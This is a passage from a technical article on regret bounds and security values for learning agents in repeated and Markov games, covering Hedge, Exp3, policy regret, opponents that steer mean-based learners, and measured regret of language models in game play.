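average reward + regret/T = max over i of u(i, ȳ) ≥ u(x*, ȳ) ≥ v.

The first inequality holds because x* is a mixture of single actions, and no mixture earns more than the best action in it. The second holds by the definition of a maximin strategy. Therefore the agent's average reward per round is at least v minus its average regret. The agent never has to find x*, which is used only in the proof. The proof doesn't use the opponent's rewards, so the result also holds in general-sum games.

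In rock-paper-scissors with the usual rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the range is twice as wide, so the bound doubles. Hedge loses at most 148 points in expectation over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0148 a round, against any opponent. Uniform play loses nothing in expectation, but Hedge can profit from weak opponents. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, use the example of an opponent that plays rock for the first half of the game and paper for the second. Uniform play still breaks even against this opponent in expectation. The best single action, paper, averages 0.5, so Hedge averages at least 0.485 in expectation.

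This safety holds over the whole game, not in each round. After the 100 rounds of paper described above, an opponent that switched to rock would win 0.60 points in expectation from the next round. The opponent has to let the learner win rewards before each such switch, which limits how often it can do this. Over 10,000 rounds, its net gain stays below 148.

In Chicken, an opponent can bully the learner despite the guarantee. Against a column player who always dares, Hedge learns to yield and earns an average reward of at least 0.244, just under its security value of 0.25.

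The argument also proves the minimax theorem. Suppose the agent in a zero-sum game runs Hedge, and the opponent sees its probabilities each round and chooses the most damaging reply. The agent's average reward is then at most max min u, since no probabilities earn more than that against their worst reply. It is also at least max over i of u(i, ȳ) minus the regret per round, and max over i of u(i, ȳ) is at least min max u. So min max u exceeds max min u by at most √(ln K / 2T) for rewards between 0 and 1. Since this holds for every T, the two values are equal.

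### How much regret is unavoidable

Suppose every action's reward in every round is a separate fair coin flip, 0 or 1. No learner can expect to earn more than T/2 over T rounds, because past flips don't help predict the next one. Each action's total has a standard deviation of (√T)/2, and when K and T are large, the highest of the K totals is about √(2 ln K) standard deviations above the mean. The learner's expected regret is therefore at least about √(T ln K / 2), which matches Hedge's bound, so no algorithm can improve the constant in that bound in general.

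For small K, there is some room to improve on Hedge's guarantee. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, every learner facing the coin flips has a regret of about 42 points on average, while Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 74.

This limit applies to regret, not to safety. An agent that knows the payoff table can guarantee its full security value by playing a maximin strategy. Some regret is unavoidable because regret compares the agent with an action it could identify only in hindsight.

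### When the agent sees only its own reward

A seller who sets a price learns what that price earned but not what other prices would have earned. This is called bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Hedge cannot use it directly, because step 2 requires a reward for every action.

The Exp3 algorithm fills in the missing rewards with estimates. If the agent played action i with probability p and earned r, Exp3 records a score of r/p for that action and 0 for all the others. An action with a 5% probability that earns 1 gets a score of 20, but it is played in only one round out of twenty on average, so its average score is exactly the true reward. Exp3 passes these scores to Hedge as if they were the true rewards. Very small probabilities would produce enormous scores, so Exp3 also plays a random action a small fraction of the time.

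The estimates are correct on average, but their noise slows learning. Hartline quotes a bound of 2.63 √(TK ln K) on the total regret, from the original analysis by Peter Auer and colleagues. For three actions and 10,000 rounds this is about 477, or 0.048 a round, more than six times Hedge's figure. The bound still grows as √T, which is the best possible rate. The number of actions now matters much more, because the agent has to try each one to learn anything about it.

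The same argument derives a worst-case reward from a regret bound when the agent sees neither the payoff table nor the opponent's actions. Such an agent can run Exp3 and get an average reward of at least its security value minus 0.048.

### Learning the security value of an unknown game

Exp3 reaches this level without the agent knowing its security value, which it often cannot learn. An opponent may leave its most damaging action unused for 9,999 rounds, and until then the agent cannot discover how bad its worst case is. The guarantee still holds, because an action can lower the agent's reward only if the opponent uses it.

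Kuminov and Tennenholtz (2008), in *As Safe As It Gets*, trace this problem back to Alfredo Baños and Nimrod Megiddo, who proved that an agent can converge to the security value of any unknown repeated game from its own rewards alone. Their method was extremely slow. Exp3 and related algorithms solved the problem efficiently, but only for games that use the same payoff table in every round.

Kuminov and Tennenholtz study games with several tables, or states, where the players' actions determine which state comes next. The agent sees the current state and the reward it receives, but doesn't know the rewards or the rules for moving between states in advance. The opponent knows everything. An untried action might lead to a bad state with no way out, so no algorithm can learn safely under those conditions. Kuminov and Tennenholtz therefore assume a "reset" action that always returns the agent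 to the start for a reward of 0. They also assume that, for any given state and action by the agent, each of the opponent's actions gives the agent a different reward.

Their algorithm optimistically assumes that every reward it has not yet seen is the highest possible and that every unknown move leads to a state that gives the maximum reward forever. It computes the safest strategy for this model of the game and plays it for a fixed number of steps. During those steps, it either earns about as much as the model predicts, which is at least the true security value, or sees something new and corrects the model. The number of possible corrections is limited, so it must eventually earn about the security value or more.

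The difficult part is working out which rewards in different rows of the table come from the same opponent action. The algorithm occasionally samples a random action and counts how often each reward appears. If the opponent uses one action much more often than another, the counts separate and the algorithm can match the rewards across rows. If the counts stay close together, the opponent is using those actions about equally often, and treating them as a single averaged action does little harm. After a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game and the required accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward is at least (1 − ε) times the best it could have guaranteed with full knowledge of the game.

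### Markov games

In a Markov game, the next state may also depend on chance. The usual model has N episodes of H steps each, and every episode starts afresh, so the game needs no reset action. A policy specifies how to act in every state at every step. A Markov policy uses only the current state and step, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened in the episode.

An agent can again compare its reward with that of the best fixed policy in hindsight or with its security value. The hindsight benchmark is more demanding because the fixed policies it considers include a maximin policy. Hedge reaches both benchmarks in a game with a single payoff table, but in Markov games the results for the two benchmarks differ, as the table below shows. S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions of the agent and the opponent, and the table omits constants and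 logarithmic factors.

| Benchmark | What the agent sees of the opponent | Regret after N episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best Markov policy | Nothing | at least min(√(2^H N), N) |
| Best Markov policy | Its actions | at least min(2^H, N) |
| Best Markov policy | Its whole policy, after each episode | at most √(H⁴S²ABN) |
| Best history-dependent policy | Its whole policy, after each episode | at least min(2^H, N) |
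| Security value | Its actions | at most √(H⁵SABN) |
| Security value | Nothing | at most H²(SA)^(1/3) N^(2/3) |

The first row and the last two come from *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Its lower bound uses a game that works like a combination lock. The agent makes H binary choices, and only one sequence leads to the high reward at the end. The opponent keeps the combination fixed but scrambles the states the agent passes through, so the agent cannot tell along the way whether it is on the right path and can only try combinations. With 20 steps there are about a million of them. The regret grows in proportion to N until the number of episodes is of that order, because a fixed policy that enters the right combination would collect the high reward every time.

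The security value in this game is a much lower standard. An opponent could change the combination at random every episode, and then any policy would succeed with probability 2^−H. An agent that never opens the lock therefore has large regret but still earns almost the security value.

The difficulty remains even when the agent sees the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin show that an opponent with memory can reproduce problems in which the agent must act on hidden information, and these problems are known to take exponentially many episodes in the worst case. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, the agent can calculate how every alternative policy would have done and run a version of Hedge over all Markov policies, which reduces its regret to order √N.

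The lower bound for history-dependent policies shows a problem with the benchmark as well as a limit on learners. The game has one state, and the agent earns 1 if it matches the opponent's final action in the episode. The opponent chooses all its actions by coin flips, so every learner succeeds half the time. But when H is large, each episode's opening moves are almost certainly unique, so some policy chosen in hindsight maps each opening to the final action that followed and gets every episode right. The learner's regret is then N/2, even though no learner could have done better than chance.

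Computation is a separate obstacle. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, consider a game with two states and two actions per player. They prove that an efficient no-regret algorithm for it would solve learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a hidden set of bits from noisy reports of whether their sum is odd or even. Cryptographers build encryption schemes on the assumption that this problem is hard. The opponent's policy can hide such a parity in the pattern of its moves, and the agent would have to find it to play a best response. Liu, Wang and Jin prove hardness even when the agent knows the game and the opponent picks from a short known list of Markov policies and reveals each choice afterwards. An efficient algorithm for this setting would imply that randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which few computer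 scientists believe. So the √N bound in the third row of the table describes how much data the agent needs, but the computation may be infeasible.

Competing with the security value avoids both obstacles. Tian and colleagues' algorithm runs a method similar to Exp3 in every state, and it treats an action's reward as the immediate reward plus an optimistic estimate of the next state's value. Those estimates change as the agent learns, so the algorithm gives recent experience extra weight. The weights from an earlier version designed for self-play would have made their regret bound grow linearly. The agent never needs to see the opponent's actions, and the bound does not depend on the number of actions the opponent has. This matters most with several opponents, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of opponents. The same bound covers a general-sum game in which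 all the other players collude against the agent.

Feasible learning can still be slow. In a game with 10 steps, 20 states at each step, 4 actions and a maximum reward of 10 points per episode, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 1 point per episode only after about 80 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the guaranteed shortfall takes eight times as many episodes. Tian and colleagues expect their algorithm to do considerably better against weak opponents, but the guarantee has to cover strong ones.

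Later work on opponents that adapt to the agent's policy has found a similar pattern. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that learning against such opponents is statistically hard in general. It obtains regret of order √T, under a stricter definition of regret, when the opponent's responses are sufficiently consistent. Some steps of its algorithms are computationally inefficient.

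### The measured regret of language models

Nobody knows how to bound the regret of a language model that plays a repeated game, so researchers have measured it instead. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B. In each round, they gave the model the loss (the reward with the sign reversed) of every action in all past rounds and asked for the probability with which it would play each action next. They told it to use this history but did not mention regret.

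No finite run can prove that regret grows more slowly than T forever. Park and colleagues therefore used two statistical tests. One counts how often the regret per round falls from one round to the next. The other fits a curve in which regret grows like T^β and checks whether β is below 1. For the longest runs, of 500 rounds with two actions, they gave GPT-4o only the total past loss of each action to keep the prompts short. The estimates of β were:

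| Losses | GPT-4o | Hedge | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Periodic | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Park and colleagues call the Hedge baseline "FTRL with entropy regularization", which is the same algorithm derived another way. An exponent of 0.85 is below 1, but not comfortably. Doubling the number of rounds would lower the regret per round by only 10%, compared with 24% for an exponent of 0.60. The estimate for the linear trend has a p-value of 0.5, so it provides almost no evidence.

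In repeated games the models did better. They played 20 runs of each of six well-known types of general-sum game, including the prisoner's dilemma, plus 50 random three-player games and 50 random four-player games. By these tests, their regret grew sublinearly in every type of game and was often lower than Hedge's. But all the players were language models, and none was playing to exploit the others.

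The results were different on two less favourable sequences. In one, the better action alternated from round to round, with some noise added. In the other, the experimenters saw the model's probabilities first, then assigned a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. This second sequence is equivalent to an opponent that knows how the agent will randomise, which is the case regret bounds are designed to cover. On both sequences, over 20 runs, neither test could reject the hypothesis that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew linearly. Hedge's regret on any such sequence of 500 rounds is at most 132, out of a possible total loss of 5,000.

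Measuring regret shows how an agent performs on the sequences it is likely to meet, which a proof leaves out. When the better action alternated without noise, GPT-4 recognised the pattern and predicted the next round. On a related sequence it achieved negative regret, meaning that it beat every fixed action. Hedge's bound does not show that this is possible. For an agent in predictable surroundings, measured regret may be more useful than a bound. But it is poor evidence about exploitation, because a hostile opponent will choose a sequence on which the agent does badly. Measured regret also depends on details that a proof would have to fix. On the related sequence, GPT-4's regret became much larger than Hedge's when GPT-4 saw totals instead of the full history.

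Park and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the good results. If a model learned from the choices of people who respond to total past losses with some random error, its choices would resemble those of the follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm. They also propose training models with regret as the loss function. They prove that this can produce a known no-regret algorithm in a model with a single attention layer, and models trained this way had sublinear regret on the two sequences on which GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the proof to probabilities over a finite set of actions, where one solution of the training problem is smoothed fictitious play, a close relative of Hedge. These proofs apply to models far smaller than any language model in use.

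For full-size models the evidence is still experimental. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model produce many sequences of decisions and repeatedly fine-tuned it on those with the lowest regret. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems with random rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it chose the action that looked best among those it had already tried. Reinforcement learning lowered the regret of the two smaller models. A 2026 survey, *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, found only a few papers that prove strong regret bounds for such systems, particularly when the rewards are adversarial.

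Newer models still have trouble with randomness, which every no-regret algorithm needs. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had models play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, with unequal prizes. It used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure what that action won. The gains below are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium. The last column is the upper confidence limit for an opponent that knows the model's exact probabilities.

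| Model | Gain without a randomiser | Gain with a randomiser | Upper limit with a randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 16.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 | 15.5 |

Access to a random number generator cut the opponent's gain by more than half for every model. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the remaining gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the upper limits do not rule out a better-informed opponent winning much more.

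A prompt can supply some of the randomness too. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model writes a random string and then derives its choice from it. A language model playing rock-paper-scissors this way averaged a score near zero in 100-game matches against ten strong bots that look for patterns. The bots saw the full history of play but the model did not, so it played a fixed mixture and could not learn to beat a weak bot. A model that passed the rewards to a Hedge routine and let a random number generator draw the action could also learn, and the bound of √(T ln K / 2) would then hold for any model.

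## Regret when the opponent reacts to the learner

External regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed. This is misleading when the opponent reacts to the learner, because the learner would have faced different moves if it had played differently. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. Liu and colleagues use the following rewards, with the row player's reward first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
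|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting earns 0.4 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 0.2 more if the other player defects. Each round of cooperation therefore adds at least 0.2 to a learner's regret relative to always defecting. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 59 over 10,000 rounds of this game, so it can cooperate in at most 294 of them on average. Two Hedge learners end up defecting against each other and earn 0.2 a round, which is their security value.

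Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who both use it always cooperate and earn 0.6 a round each. After T rounds, each has an external regret of 0.4T, because constant defection would have earned 1 a round if the opponent had still cooperated every time. But a tit-for-tat opponent would have defected from the second round on. Over 10,000 rounds, each player earns 6,000 points. External regret is calculated against 10,000 points, although constant defection would have earned only about 2,001.

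### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed comparing the learner with what would really have happened. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the learner's reward in round t after it has played the actions a₁ to aₜ. This function already includes the opponent's reactions. Then

policy regret = max over a of Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a) − E[Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

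External regret has rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) in the first sum instead. That sum is the total reward for playing a in every round while the opponent reacts only to the actions the learner actually played. If the opponent doesn't react at all, the two measures are the same.

Against tit-for-tat, the best constant action is to cooperate, so a learner that always cooperates has no policy regret. Hedge mostly defects, and after 10,000 rounds its policy regret is more than 3,700 points.

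Arora, Dekel and Tewari also point out that a learner can have low external regret by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose the opponent responds to one action by making every action worth nothing in the next round. A learner that keeps playing that action earns almost nothing, but its external regret stays tiny because no other action would have earned more in those rounds.

### An opponent that never forgets the first move

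No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. A learner with K actions must start with some action y with probability at least 1/K. An opponent can behave so that a learner that starts with y earns 0 in every later round, and any other learner earns 1, whatever they play after the first round. Constantly playing some other action would have earned 1 in each later round, so the expected policy regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/K, which is about 5,000 points for two actions and 10,000 rounds. The external regret is zero, because all actions earn the same from the second round on.

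A cleverer learner would not help, since it has no information about the opponent when it makes the first move. An opponent can also target a particular algorithm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent that runs a copy of Exp3 and sets each action's loss to the probability that Exp3 will play it next. Exp3 ends up playing all K actions equally often and loses 1/K a round. If the learner had stuck to a single action, the copy would have moved away from that action and the losses would have shrunk.

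### Opponents with a limited memory

Low policy regret becomes possible if the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to convert an ordinary no-regret algorithm for this purpose. The learner divides the game into blocks of τ rounds and plays the same action throughout each block. At the end of the block, it gives the algorithm the average reward as if the block had been a single round. If the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and τ is larger than m, then

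policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

In the first term, the algorithm plays only T/τ rounds, but each one counts τ times. The second term covers the first m rounds of every block, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous block. The last term allows for an unfinished final block. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. For Exp3, the best block length grows as T^(1/3) and the policy regret as T^(2/3). The learner doesn't need to know m, although the bound increases with it. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that later work by Ofer Dekel and others proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate than T^(2/3) when it sees only its own rewards.

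Tit-for-tat has a memory of one round, so the bound applies to it. With the Exp3 bound from the previous section and blocks of 16 rounds, the learner averages at least 0.41 over 10,000 rounds. With blocks of 75 rounds, it averages at least 0.56 over a million. It learns to cooperate without being told that its opponent plays tit-for-tat, but slowly. Halving the guaranteed shortfall takes eight times as many rounds.

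### When both players are learners

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible, even though low policy regret seems the more demanding standard. In one of their examples, the learner chooses between two actions, A and B. After two As in a row, another A earns ½ and a B earns 1. All other plays earn 0.

 

Always playing A earns ½ a round, which is the best possible long-run average, because the learner earns nothing in the two rounds after each B. But its external regret is T/2, since B would have earned 1 after every recorded pair of As. To keep its external regret low, a learner must play B almost every time it has just played two As. It then averages at most 1/3 a round, so its policy regret is at least about T/6.

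An opponent that pursues its own reward is less likely to behave so perversely. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that two players have low external regret and low policy regret if both use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves barely changes what the algorithm does next. Hedge and Exp3 are both stable. The result uses a modified definition of policy regret that replaces only the learner's last m actions in each round, and a stable opponent hardly reacts to such a short change.

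Low policy regret does not lead to cooperation. Two Hedge players that defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma have low policy regret, because neither could have made the other cooperate by playing differently. Tit-for-tat is not stable, since its next move depends entirely on its opponent's last move.

The same paper describes where play between learners with low policy regret can settle. Learners with low external regret approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action while the others played as before. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only one. Learners with low policy regret approach a policy equilibrium, in which no player would gain by such a switch once the others' reactions are taken into account. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, so low policy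 regret doesn't guarantee cooperation. It does allow cooperation, because mutual tit-for-tat is also a policy equilibrium, since a player who switched to constant defection would soon face defection in return.

### Partners that always forgive

Economists reached a similar conclusion. In *On the Impossibility of Regret Minimization in Repeated Games*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) criticise external regret for ignoring how a player's actions affect its opponents' later behaviour. They find that no learner can guarantee low regret under a definition that accounts for this effect. Their journal article, *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (2012), shows that a single slightly responsive player is enough to make no-regret play impossible.

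The opponent in the first-move argument never forgives. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) examine whether learning is possible with more forgiving partners. They measure regret by the long-run average reward, and call a partner "open-ended" if committing to a fixed action eventually earns the same average whatever happened before, so that early mistakes don't permanently lower the average the learner can earn.

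If the learner can also judge an action reliably after a fixed number of rounds, known algorithms achieve no regret. This condition fails against many ordinary learning rules. Fictitious play, for example, best-responds to the average of the other player's past actions. If the learner has played one action for 1,000 rounds, it may need to play another for about 1,000 more before a partner using fictitious play switches its own action. Each trial takes longer as the game goes on, so no fixed number of rounds is enough.

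Loftin and Oliehoek prove that without such a fixed horizon, no algorithm can succeed against every open-ended partner. Their game has N actions, and the learner earns 1 if it matches its partner and 0 otherwise. The proof builds a different partner for each kind of learner:

- If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has very probably settled. From then on it matches only the action that the learner was least likely to choose.
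- If the learner never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long it will stay with its current action. The partner plays at random for that long and would start matching only if the learner stayed longer.

In the second case, every action would eventually earn 1 a round, but the learner keeps giving up on each one too early and averages about 1/N. A learner may also choose at random between settling and exploring, but combining the two constructions shows that for any learner, some partner causes an average regret of nearly ½ × ((N − 2)/N)². This is 0.06 for three actions and approaches ½ as N grows.

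The partner must know the learner's algorithm extremely well. If the learner decides at random whether ever to settle, the partner's strategy may not be computable. It remains open whether some computable learner can succeed against every computable open-ended partner.

### Policy regret in Markov games

In a Markov game, a learner has many more policies to choose from, and an opponent can react differently to each. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* studies opponents that choose their policy after seeing the learner's policy for the current episode, and possibly its policies from earlier episodes. The game has H steps per episode, S states, and A and B actions for the learner and opponent. The paper's main results over T episodes are as follows, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

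| Opponent | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Remembers all the learner's past policies | at least in proportion to T |
| Ignores the learner but changes its policy arbitrarily | at least √T times a factor that can be exponential in H |
| Reacts to the current policy by a fixed rule | at least min(T, A^(HS)) |
| Reacts by a fixed and consistent rule | at most H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT) |

A^(HS) in the third row is the number of deterministic policies the learner has. With two actions, five states and five steps, there are already 33 million. The learner has to try them all because the opponent may respond to each in an unrelated way. Seeing the opponent's policy after every episode was enough for low external regret, but it doesn't help here because the learner can't infer the opponent's reply to one policy from its reply to another.

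A consistent opponent's behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the learner does in that state and step, so the learner can combine what it has seen in different episodes to predict replies to policies it has never tried. The paper argues that it is natural to assume self-interested opponents are consistent. But the assumption is restrictive, because an opponent that plans ahead will choose its move partly according to what the learner will do in later states.

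If the opponent always best-responds to the learner's current policy, the benchmark in policy regret is the learner's Stackelberg value, so a learner with low policy regret earns nearly that much.

### Repeated Policy Regret

All these measures compare the learner with a fixed action or policy. Liu and colleagues allow the alternative to react to the history of play and to change during the game. They call the resulting measure Repeated Policy Regret. Let π be the learner's strategy, σ the opponents' strategies, and U(π, σ) the learner's total expected reward over T rounds. Each strategy is a rule that gives the probability of every action after every history. Then

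Repeated Policy Regret = max over π̂ of U(π̂, σ) − U(π, σ),

where π̂ ranges over a chosen set of alternative strategies, called comparators. The opponents' rules stay fixed, but their moves change when the history changes.

When two players use tit-for-tat, this regret is 0.4 in total, however long the game lasts. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 1 and then 0, less than the 1.2 from cooperating twice. Defecting increases a player's total payoff only in the last round, when the opponent can no longer respond.

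#### The necessary conditions

Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low regret of this kind unless there are limits on both the comparator and the opponents.

The total change in the comparator's strategy must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Suppose the learner has to guess which side of a coin the opponent will show, and the opponent always shows the side that the learner is less likely to guess. The learner is wrong at least half the time, while a comparator that can change freely every round is always right, so the regret is at least T/2.

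The comparator must not have a perfect memory either, because it could then use a fixed rule that counts the rounds played and looks up the right guess for each.

The opponents' memory must also be imperfect, and limiting it to the last round is not enough. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, the opponent responds in round two to the learner's first action, then repeats its own previous move in every later round. It looks back only one round, yet the learner's first action determines its behaviour forever, as in the first-move argument.

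Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the opponent's memory fades exponentially. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1. Two of their algorithms have guarantees only for γ up to 1/8 in two-player games. This limit is severe because, by the L = 0 case, an opponent with two actions can then shift its probability of cooperating by at most 7 percentage points, whatever the learner has done.

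#### The three algorithms

The learner's reward depends on products of its own probabilities in successive rounds, which makes the optimisation problem non-convex and hard to solve. The three algorithms handle this differently. In the table, P is the total change in the comparator's strategy over the game, m is the number of past rounds the algorithm uses, and n is the number of possible outcomes of a round (four in the prisoner's dilemma).

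| Method | Assumption about the opponents | Guarantee, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed leader with a solver for non-convex problems | Fading memory | Total regret of T^0.8 × P^0.2, plus errors from the solver and from forgotten rounds |
| Gradient descent on a simpler, local regret | Fading memory | Average local regret of n^(m+1) × √(P/T), plus an error for forgotten rounds |
| Optimising how often each recent history occurs | Memory of M rounds, some random play, and slow changes of strategy | Average regret of at most ε once T reaches about Δ/ε⁴ |

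The first method restarts regularly to track a changing comparator. It assumes that a solver can find nearly optimal strategies, which may be computationally infeasible.

The local regret in the second row adds up what the learner could have gained by changing its strategy in one round at a time, with the others left unchanged. This makes the problem convex, but local regret doesn't directly measure the gain from a plan that takes several rounds. The bound also weakens as memory grows. For two players and γ = 1/8, the error for forgotten rounds is of order (5/8)^(m+1), so reducing it below 0.01 takes m = 9, which makes the factor n^(m+1) about a million.

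The third method treats the last M rounds as the state of a Markov game. Instead of choosing probabilities directly, it chooses how often each combination of recent history and action should occur, which makes the average reward a linear function of these frequencies. Halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds if Δ, the total change in the strategies of the comparator and the opponents, stays the same. Of the three guarantees, only this one covers a strongly reactive opponent, such as one that plays tit-for-tat but makes a random mistake 5% of the time. None covers exact tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat gives some actions a probability of zero.

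All three methods also use the opponents' full strategies from past rounds, including how they would have acted after histories that never occurred. A record of the opponents' moves doesn't contain this information.

#### Equilibria and the Stag Hunt

If all players achieve low Repeated Policy Regret over a block of rounds, repeating their strategies from that block forever gives an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium. No player can then gain much by deviating after any history, even one that normal play would never reach, as long as the deviation also changes slowly. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for local regret, but only if the comparator can vary without limit, and their gradient method has no guarantee in that case. A separate algorithm, run for all the players, computes an approximate subgame-perfect coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of order T^(−2/7) after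 T iterations. Permanent mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is also subgame-perfect, so these results don't show that learners will cooperate.

Liu and colleagues tested local regret minimisation in the Stag Hunt, where two players earn 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but in a single round hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player does so with a probability above 2/3. Both players minimised local regret with memories of one, two and three rounds, using random starting strategies, a learning rate of 0.01, and 10,000 runs of 100,000 iterations each. They reached the better equilibrium, worth 1 each, more often. Because both players used the same algorithm, the experiment provides some evidence about cooperation between similar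 learners but does not test resistance to exploitation.

### What the bounds promise against an exploiter

Low policy regret can help a learner stand firm against an opponent that would back down. Suppose the opponent in Chicken best-responds to the learner's last move, so it dares after the learner yields and yields after the learner dares. Always daring then earns 1 in every round after the first. Exp3 with blocks of 75 rounds is guaranteed an average payoff of about 0.96 over a million rounds. If the opponent always dares, its moves don't depend on the learner's, and a learner with low policy regret yields just as Hedge does.

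Low policy regret against constant actions does not guarantee the worst-case reward that low external regret does. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who remembers one round can always play the move that beats the learner's last one. Any constant action then loses every round after the first, so a learner can lose nearly every round and still have no policy regret. With blocks of 12 rounds, the block method loses at least 11 rounds in each block, whereas ordinary Hedge would nearly break even.

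Comparing the learner with mixed strategies avoids this problem. Repeated Policy Regret can include a maximin strategy among its comparators because such a strategy needs no memory and never changes. Low regret then again guarantees the learner nearly its security value. But the algorithms are sure to achieve low regret only against opponents that satisfy their assumptions, and an exploiter can violate these by holding a grudge, changing its rule abruptly or concealing its strategy.

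## Learners that an opponent can steer, and swap regret

Hedge chooses actions based on their total past rewards, giving old rounds the same weight as new ones. An opponent that knows this can build up a history that favours one action, then change its play and profit until the totals no longer favour that action. In some games the opponent earns far more this way than its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to one mixed strategy, even though the learner's external regret stays within the Hedge bound. To rule out this kind of steering, a learner has to keep its swap regret low, which is a stricter standard than low external regret.

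### Building up a history and then switching

Deng and colleagues use the following game. The opponent chooses the row, and its reward comes first in each cell. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which would earn it 2, but it can't get this by committing to a fixed strategy. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 a round. If it commits to playing Bottom at most half the time, no column gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

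Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The opponent plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001 to 5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
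| 5,501 to 10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

In the first half, Left builds a small lead and Mid falls far behind. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Mid immediately becomes the best reply, but it takes 5,000 rounds to make up its losses. Left loses its lead after 500 rounds, and Right, whose total is always 0, then leads until the end. The opponent averages 0.9 a round.

The learner finishes with a total of 0. No single action would have earned more over the whole game, so it has no external regret. It has also received its security value, which is 0. Yet it played Right for 4,500 rounds in which the opponent always played Bottom, and Mid would have earned it a point in each of those rounds.

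Hedge shifts between actions more gradually than this learner. When Hedge's learning rate is tuned for 10,000 rounds, the opponent misses some rewards early on, while the probability of Left is rising, but still makes about 7,850 points, or 0.79 a round.

### Which learners are open to this

The same plan works against any mean-based learner. Over T rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than γT below another's. It is mean-based if this holds for some γ that shrinks to zero as T grows. Hedge, Exp3 and follow the perturbed leader are all mean-based.

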